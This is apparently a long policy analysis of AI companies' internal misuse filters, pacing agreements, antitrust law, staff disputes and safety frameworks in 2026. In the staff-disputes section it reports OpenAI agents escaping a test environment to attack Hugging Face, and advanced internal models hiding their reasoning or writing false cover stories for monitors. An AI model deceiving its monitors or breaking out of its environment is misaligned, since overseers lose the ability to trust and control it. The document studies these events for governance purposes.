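Anthropic has also decided to restrict internal use directly. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the period of rapid automation, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Using a model from Lifland's group, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence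 by 37 days. The delays are small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

So a two-week restriction on insiders could have more effect than a six-week delay in training. The restriction is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone, as one would expect from a company worried that it would fall behind if it acted alone.

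Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning and the shares had fallen the week before, but it counts against the idea that investors always punish a company for slowing down.

### Liability, reputation and customers

In the two-company example, lowering the filters benefits the company because it gains 15 points and itself suffers only 10 points of harm. The choice would reverse if the company's own losses rose by more than 5 points. Lawsuits could raise them that much by making the company pay for harm to others.

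Amodei supports this kind of liability. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that AI companies should be responsible for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obey an AI safety law. He doesn't think liability is enough without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees, and calls liability a vital tool that is insufficient alone because "the incentives do not line up".

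Victims would find it hard to sue over a lowered internal filter. They would have to discover that the filter was off and that this contributed to the harm, and the company holds most of the records. If only a quarter of such cases came to light, a court would have to award 24 points in each of them to add 6 points to the expected cost of lowering. The damages from a catastrophe could also exceed what the company is worth, and the company could not pay the excess.

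Reputation affects companies through the choices other people make, such as where to work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media, and calls the overall effect a race to the top. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

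Mowshowitz thinks the recruiting effect is real, but he is slightly worried that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may say whatever they think the company wants to hear, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits care about. He also thinks that the standard Anthropic treats as the "top" is far too low, and that a company doesn't need to lead the race to set an example.

The effect is weaker for filters on internal use, because recruits can't see them until after they join. A company that behaves well to attract recruits and customers has less reason to do so where they can't see its behavior. Amodei's own list of costly safety choices is weak evidence about internal filters, because outsiders could observe nearly everything on it. The list includes strict biology filters, holding back Mythos, backing state AI laws and refusing to sell to companies based in China.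 Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a lot, though he thinks circumstances forced several of them.

Customers may not push companies towards caution. Many want fewer refusals, as the complaints about Fable 5's biology filter showed. Some also want faster progress, and a group of subscribers went to court over it in September.

### Why agreements are difficult

If both companies in the example could make a binding promise to keep their filters on, each would get 50 instead of 30. Persuasion alone has a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking every lab to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this is because none could be confident the others would pause too.

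Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause are demanding. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

To solve the verification problem, Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in each company with roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He calls this the key step for making any commitment on pacing verifiable, and Anthropic has adopted it unilaterally. On 29 September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"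 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A promise of self-policing would do little to reassure a company that doubts its rivals.

#### Chinese developers

An agreement among American companies doesn't bind Chinese ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than that lead, so he wants an international deal. Amodei's essays also propose working with China on safety while using export controls to hold back Chinese developers.

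This is a serious objection to a long pause but a weak one to keeping misuse filters on. Even if the filters took up 3% of every researcher's time and slowed progress in proportion, an American company with a six-month lead would lose only about 11 days of it over a year. The objection is stronger against restrictions such as a 90-day wait before using each new model, which Lifland expects to delay progress by months.

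A stolen model would help a Chinese competitor more than those 11 days would. If lower security inside an American company makes theft even slightly more likely, competition with China could be a reason to keep the protections on.

#### The antitrust dispute

Rival companies that agree to slow down may be breaking US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead thinks a court could treat a coordinated pause as one of these.

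Felstead explains that the legal risk depends on how a pause is arranged. A company that pauses on its own takes little risk, since it has agreed to nothing. The risk is higher if each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor that tests models and triggers pauses, although he considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement between the companies. A formal agreement of that kind carries the greatest risk. The features that would make it work, such as duties to notify one another and penalties for cheating, are also evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

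Arguing that the agreement was for safety may not help. The US Supreme Court once rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation and the risk of triple damages, even if the company would eventually win.

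On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it the same day. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies six days later. The plaintiffs argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. They want to represent all paying subscribers nationwide. They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

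The facts described there seem like weak evidence of a conspiracy, because publicly stating support is very different from promising to hold back a product. But the suit shows that even open discussion can quickly lead to court, and a cautious lawyer might now advise executives to say less about pacing.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption the companies sought as broad and reports that the Trump administration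 dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) also call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Specialists disagree about how much new law the companies need. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to work together than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing antitrust law allows such cooperation or regulators need to give clearer guidance. Felstead thinks a law requiring every company to stop at certain thresholds would be the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal duty aren't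 conspiring, but he doesn't expect one soon.

An agreement to keep internal misuse filters on should be easier to defend than a pause, because it doesn't limit what anyone sells. Subscribers could still complain that it slows research, but the strength of their complaint would depend on how much it does. If the filters take up only a few minutes of a researcher's day, a court would have little to object to. Companies would also have less need for an agreement in that case, since each would do better to keep its filters on anyway.

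### Why promises about internal filters are hard to trust

Agreements matter most for safeguards that take a lot of time, such as strict sandboxes, human review and waiting periods. These are also hard for rivals to observe. When a company releases a model, competitors can test it the same day, but they can't see which classifiers run on the company's employee accounts or whether its research agents have internet access.

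The two-company example can show how much this matters. Suppose that both companies promise to keep their safeguards, and that A considers breaking the promise in secret. It would get 55 instead of 50, a gain of 5. If B finds out, it lowers its own safeguards in the next round, and both companies get 30 in that round instead of 50. A therefore loses 20 if B catches it. With d as the chance of being caught, A does better to keep its promise when

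20 × d > 5,

which means that d has to be above 25%. Competitors would almost certainly notice a public release that broke the rules. They might never notice an exemption that only a few dozen employees know about. If B would retaliate for longer, a lower chance of detection would be enough, but B also has to avoid retaliating over a false rumour.

Embedded evaluators could considerably raise the chance of detection if they can inspect a company's systems directly. Otherwise they would rely on what the company believes about itself, which can be wrong. For example, during the gap on its contractor platforms, Anthropic could have promised its rivals in good faith, but wrongly, that its biological-weapons classifiers were on.

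## How staff and executives have fought over internal safeguards

An AI company's employees can often see which safeguards it uses on its own staff and research agents, although its rivals can't. In 2026 some employees disagreed with executives about monitoring, security, the pace of development and which models to release. Some objected in public, and others objected privately and later talked to reporters. A news search found no public report of staff and executives fighting over whether to lower misuse filters for internal research. The closest criticism came from the GovAI researchers whose briefing Gioino covered, who work outside the companies. An argument over filters could easily have stayed private, because several of the known disputes became public only through leaks or dismissals.

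| Dispute | Subject | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two OpenAI employees' warnings before the Hugging Face attack | Monitoring of tests, and security | Emails that reporters saw, and the employees' unnamed accounts |
| Earlier complaints by OpenAI staff | Security | Five unnamed people, and a former researcher's public post |
| What to do with the strongest models | Release, internal use and training | More than two dozen unnamed sources |
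| OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers | Handling of information, and work with outside evaluators | A signed letter, public posts, company statements and a company memo |
| The petition on pacing | Speed of automated AI research | A signed statement |
| The status of OpenAI's preparedness team | Who assesses catastrophic risks | A newspaper report and the company's denial |

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

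Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed the company's top executives, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time.

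Reporters saw the messages, so the warning is well documented. The claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from the two employees. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same story, adds that the two employees described months of similar complaints from colleagues and said the company had ignored each one or acted on it too slowly.

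OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He accepted that OpenAI needed to improve its safety practices faster, and said it had slowed some development. In 凤凰网's account, he did not dispute that the exchange with the two employees took place.

The employees had identified a real weakness, since OpenAI failed to notice the attack while it was happening. But better monitoring might not have been enough, because staff had let the test continue after an earlier alert.

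The executives' reason for refusing was the release date, but the attack itself led to a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training. Suppose that better monitoring would have delayed the tests by d days. Counting only research time, it was worth having if it reduced the chance of a two-week pause by more than

d / 14.

A two-day delay would therefore have saved at least as much time as it took, on average, if it made such a pause 15 percentage points less likely. The executives couldn't have known these numbers in advance, and the pause affected only some of OpenAI's work. Still, a release date alone isn't a good reason to skip monitoring if skipping it is likely to cause a longer delay.

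This dispute was about monitoring and not filters, but monitoring matters most in tests that have to run with the filters off.

Employees also told reporters that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Sam Altman wasn't closely involved, according to 凤凰网. Outsiders had trouble getting OpenAI to listen too. In July researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was pathetic how far they had gone to demonstrate the flaw. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

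### Older complaints about security

Complaints about OpenAI's security began before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Employees took their concerns to top leaders and the board. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

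These employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred attackers, but an AI agent can now search it for them. OpenAI says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights.

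Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokeswoman, told reporters the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and hostile states. One unnamed source said an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security in August.

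In October US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an employee AI tool to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. If the allegation is true, he misused an internal AI system in a way that a filter for weapons advice or attack code wouldn't have stopped, though tighter limits on which documents the tool could open for him might have.

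Employees who doubt their company's security have a good reason to oppose exemptions from the filters, which make a stolen account more dangerous.

### Release, internal use or no training at all

By November 2026 the argument had shifted to OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest models. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies had also discussed reserving future models for internal use.

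Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

The insiders are unnamed, and we can't tell from two dozen people how common these views are among thousands of employees. But with that many sources, the story is unlikely to reflect only one or two people with a grievance.

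Some evidence also counts against the fear about profits. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI made the decision because researchers had raised safety concerns. Its executives were under heavy public pressure at the time, so this doesn't establish what they would do under less pressure.

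Internal safeguards matter more when a company keeps a model in-house. Withholding the model from customers protects the public from their misuse, but employees and their agents can still use it, and most outside researchers never get to test it. The company also still has a commercial motive to use the model, because it can help build the next one.

Mills's sources also said that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" to satisfy human monitors. If so, the models most likely to stay inside the companies are also among the hardest to monitor. Logs would still record what an employee asked such a model to do, but would be less reliable evidence of what the model was trying to do.

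### The three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni had tested models for misbehaviour and worked with other companies on commitments to ensure that people can follow what a model is doing by reading its reasoning.

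OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Kelvin Chan's Associated Press report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not give more specific reasons. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that OpenAI said the three broke policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group.

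The researchers answered in public posts and in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they followed the company's working norms at the time.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
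| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared intellectual property, removed sensitive details from materials, and coordinated with board members and senior executives |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

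In the letter, they also deny that any of them leaked a story to The Information, a technology news site, about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They write that the story undermined their work to limit such designs.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information OpenAI thinks each person mishandled. Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", so an employee could have acted in good faith and still shared something that executives wanted to keep inside the company. But if the rules were that unsettled, OpenAI had a strong reason to explain them before dismissing anyone for breaking them.

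The three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to keep its most advanced models monitorable, and to let its safety researchers speak openly with outside experts under clear rules. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. It gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

Neither side describes a disagreement over filters for internal research. The dismissals could still affect how safely a company can lower its filters, because it needs employees who will speak up when an exemption goes wrong. Korbak and colleagues feared that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak up.

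### The petition and what researchers can influence

Korbak and colleagues credit Wang with coining "pacing", the term used in the title of the July petition *Pacing the Frontier*. They count 394 OpenAI employees among its 1,386 signatories across the leading AI companies, more than a quarter of the total. The petition was about the speed of automated AI research, not filters for staff. It was addressed to the US government, so employees could sign it without opposing their own executives.

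Researchers have unusual power over their employers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, explains that the best are so scarce that companies have offered some hundreds of millions of dollars. After some researchers criticised a pro-AI political group, Brockman dropped plans to give it another $25 million. Employees say they also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology.

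The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. Earlier in the year, employees had also complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

Staff have the most influence over decisions that many of them know about, such as a political donation or a position on a bill. Only a few people may know that a team is using a model with a filter off, and they may be contractors or junior staff, whom the company can replace far more easily than a famous researcher.

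### Whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, and the company described the change as streamlining before a public share sale (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

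OpenAI denied this, telling Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, through a spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web admitted that it should have asked the company before publishing. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added the denial on 18 August.

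Both sides accept that different people lead the work on different risks, so the dispute is partly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Constantin worried that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI's answer partly addresses this concern, since one person is in charge of all three areas. But some decisions involve several risks at once. For example, a researcher's request to have an agent write attack code for an experiment on automating AI research concerns both cybersecurity and self-improvement. With separate leaders, it may be less clear who should consider the two risks together.

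The dispute is about who assesses the risks. It doesn't tell us whether OpenAI changed any filter.

### Formal channels for objections

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set out who decides on safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior safety staff, reviews the evidence about a model and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Employees can report suspected breaches of the framework under a separate policy on raising concerns.

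Under this system, the executives responsible for releasing a model on time also decide on its safeguards, unless the board intervenes. The two employees who warned about monitoring wrote directly to top executives, and the earlier complaints about security reached the board. In both cases, the employees thought the people they told did too little.

Under the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in 2025, teams with relevant knowledge gave feedback on the company's reports about a model's capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision. Staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to that officer. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to provide a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. It also promised not to stop anyone from raising safety concerns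 through non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company.

A channel for reporting noncompliance helps only if someone recognises a breach. While the biological-weapons classifiers were off on Anthropic's contractor platforms, the company had not considered those platforms a source of risk. The rules may also allow a filter to be lowered for a researcher, in which case there is no breach to report. An employee who thinks the exemption is unwise then has to persuade the managers who approved it.

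The chance that at least one person reports a problem also depends on how many people know about it. If each of them decides independently, the formula used earlier for hijacked accounts gives that chance.

| People who know | Each has a 20% chance of reporting | Each has a 5% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 14% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |

These probabilities are illustrative, and colleagues often discuss a problem before anyone reports it, so their choices aren't independent. But if fear of dismissal makes each person less willing to report, a small group is much less likely to raise the alarm. This is a drawback of the limited exemption, which reduces the risk of misuse by keeping the group small. A company could compensate by giving its list of exemptions to safety staff outside the research team, or to an outside evaluator whom its executives can't dismiss.

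## What companies have promised and what the law requires

An employee who wants to report a lowered filter needs a rule to cite, and few exist. Company policies and the new AI laws mostly cover what a company may release to the public. Their rules on internal use mainly cover model theft and model misbehaviour. They largely leave companies to decide which staff may use a model without misuse filters.

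### Six policies compared

Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, and version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July, was still current. The table gives the date of each policy because companies revise them often, and later versions may have different terms.

| Company and policy | Does it cover internal use? | Must insiders have misuse filters? | Must the company monitor internal agents? | Who approves safeguards | Who checks | What follows a breach |
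|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Yes, for misbehaving models and automated research | No, but it recommends limits on insiders once AI greatly speeds up research | It plans to log all critical AI development | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An outside firm reviews procedure about once a year | Investigation; the board hears of serious cases |
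| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Partly | No, only for outside release | Monitoring is one of several accepted safeguards | Company leadership, on the advice of a safety group | A board committee | Investigation of staff reports |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Yes, for large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research | No | It proposes monitoring for models that might undermine human control | Internal councils | Mainly the same councils | No set penalty |
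| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Only by limiting who may use a dangerous model | No | No | Senior managers | Mainly its own staff | No set penalty |
| SpaceX's AI division, xAI Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Barely; it plans to measure internal use | No | No | Staff responsible for each risk | Mainly its own staff | No set penalty |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Mainly the security of the model | No | No | Executive officers or their delegates | Internal audit and the board | No set penalty |

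None of these policies specifies who can exempt an employee from a filter, so the table lists whoever approves safeguards in general. A research manager, a security team or an engineer changing a setting could therefore grant an exemption without breaking the policy.

Google DeepMind's framework is one of the few that require a decision before wide internal use. If a model reaches certain levels of skill at AI research, the company reviews a safety case before deploying it internally on a large scale, as it would before a public release. The review covers whether the model could cause harm by speeding up research or acting on its own, so the company could approve a model that staff use without a weapons filter.

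Meta's framework more directly restricts who can access a model. If a model could significantly help with a catastrophic cyberattack or weapon, Meta doesn't release it and limits access to a core research team. If a model is even more dangerous, the framework requires Meta to stop development and limit access to a small number of experts.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't, a change it made in February 2026 because of competition.

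For known types of chemical and biological weapons, the company plans to keep or improve its existing protections. These include blocking classifiers and "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". The policy therefore provides for exemptions, but it doesn't define a trusted user or limit how many there can be. Under the matching industry recommendation, a developer should show that neither stolen model weights nor its "product surfaces", which don't include internal research tools, will make an attack significantly more likely.

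An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, in effect from October 2024, was more specific. It required intensive red-teaming for products open to the public, but access controls and monitoring instead for internal use and trusted outsiders. It didn't require misuse filters for staff. The later gap in logging on the contractor platforms is hard to reconcile with the monitoring requirement.

The strictest language on insiders in Version 3.4 concerns automated research. Anthropic recommends that, once AI dramatically accelerates AI development, a developer make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access couldn't get significant help from AI in causing a catastrophe. The developer should account for internal tools that are "less restricted than product surfaces". Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, with controls or monitoring strong enough to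 stop contractors and employees, including the chief executive, from getting around it.

This is the closest that any of the six policies comes to a rule about filters for staff, and Anthropic has now reached the point at which it applies. The company counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research, and if the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of progress in one year. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Because gains multiply, a year at double the rate would bring a gain of

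9 × 9 = 81.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner observes that the filing is consistent with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, in which Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider that particular model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

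Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its redactions are serious enough to prevent a reader from judging its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it crosses the automated-research threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed the threshold but no single model has, Anthropic could argue that an outside review isn't required yet.

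Anthropic had also revised the threshold in July, four months before declaring that it had been met. Under the new wording, the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Thezvi finds the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. He no longer takes such thresholds literally, because he expects any leading company to change one if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects companies to respond to an obviously risky model even if it falls short of the threshold. He would still rather they kept to their thresholds, since their purpose is to settle the decision in advance.

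Anthropic also promises to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is much better than its own and it could copy it at similar or lower cost. A competitor that kept misuse filters on for nearly all its staff, and let outsiders confirm this, could use that promise to put pressure on Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't promise to delay any model in the meantime.

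### Unreleased models and the review before internal use

Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and any internal model that Anthropic decides could pose significantly greater risks of high-stakes misbehaviour or automated research than the models in an earlier report. Any model doing large-scale research with full autonomy qualifies automatically. If Anthropic identifies such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

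These tests don't cover misuse. The risk of chemical and biological weapons can trigger a new analysis for a public model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors, but not for an internal model. So if an unreleased model were much better at weapons design but no better at research, staff could use it without a filter and Anthropic wouldn't have to report on it.

The 30 days also start only when Anthropic decides that a model is significantly riskier, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision. The August 2026 report came out on 14 August and covered events up to 15 July, and the next is due in mid-February 2027. If a model went into internal use on 16 July and Anthropic didn't consider it significantly riskier, outsiders could wait seven months to hear about it, or never hear about it.

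The August Risk Report did describe the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models" internally and that Model 2 is one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Without the report, the public would probably know nothing about Model 2. Other exploratory versions may be harmless and hardly used, but outsiders can't check because they have no list of them.

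Anthropic also reviews some models before staff can use them widely. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour alignment review of an early version, meant to prevent the model from damaging internal systems. The August Risk Report likewise covers such reviews in its chapter on misbehaving models. A 24-hour review allows time for many automated tests, but leaves people little time to read the results and investigate anything odd.

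The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't require this review or set a minimum length for it. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions. When Anthropic starts using a significantly riskier model between reports, the next report has to explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. The explanation could improve later decisions, but staff and their agents would already have been using the model for months.

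Anthropic's employees are more able than the public to notice an omission. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Report, and other staff with regular clearance get a lightly redacted version. Until July all of them were supposed to get the full text, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information had become too sensitive to share throughout a growing company.

### The 14-day wait

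In November, Amodei announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would "not apply that model to research aimed at improving the capabilities" of future models (reproduced in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

The wait restricts one use of a new model and leaves most others alone.

| Activity in the first 14 days | Does the wait prevent it? |
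|---|---|
| Using the new model to design better training methods for its successor | Yes |
| Using an older model for the same work | No |
| Testing what the new model can do | No |
| Using the new model for safety research | No, unless the work also aims to improve capabilities |
| Letting staff use the new model with a misuse filter off | No |

Some cases are unclear. The wait begins after training, so the wording doesn't settle whether researchers can use an unfinished version before then. It also doesn't specify how large an improvement must be for a model to "advance the frontier". Model 2, for example, is only slightly ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index but well ahead on its test of research work. A safety project could also unintentionally produce a method that makes later models more capable.

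A company could use the two weeks to test a model before the model helps build the next one. But Amodei's pledge doesn't require particular tests or an outside reviewer, and it would let the company use the model on the fifteenth day whatever the results.

Häggström considers the wait hopelessly short. He assumes that Anthropic will build six more generations of Claude before it loses the ability to stop its AI, and that nobody makes any progress during each wait. Even then, the delay would come to only

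6 × 14 = 84 days.

His second assumption is generous. Gould and Bostock estimate 37 days, which is less than half as long. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any opportunity to delay doing so, whatever its competitors decide.

The effect of the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require depends on how often new models arrive. If a company finished a new frontier model every 91 days, a 14-day wait would keep its researchers on the previous model about 15% of the time, a 60-day wait 66% of the time, and a 90-day wait 99% of the time. A 90-day wait would also give evaluators nearly three months with each new model.

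Anthropic may soon add more on this subject. The company's October roadmap promises a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic treats roadmap goals as public targets that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks three abilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has High capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical capability if it could open up new ones. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards for a High model before deployment. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, and it pledged to halt development until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

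OpenAI's framework sets different requirements for external release and internal use of models rated High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI needs safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model to outsiders, and safeguards against misbehaviour by the model before it uses one internally on a large scale. It must protect the model from theft in both cases. Under these rules, OpenAI could give its researchers a High model without the weapons classifier, but it would have more trouble justifying thousands of unmonitored agents.

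OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024. OpenAI requires tighter security at that level. A model reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it delivers a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. The two companies measure progress differently, but a twofold speed-up could cross Anthropic's threshold and remain far below OpenAI's Critical level.

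In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company treated as High in cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misbehaviour that its framework required. Fortune reported that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had intended the requirement only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. Even if that was the intention, a safeguard is less dependable if the company can decide what it means after releasing a model.

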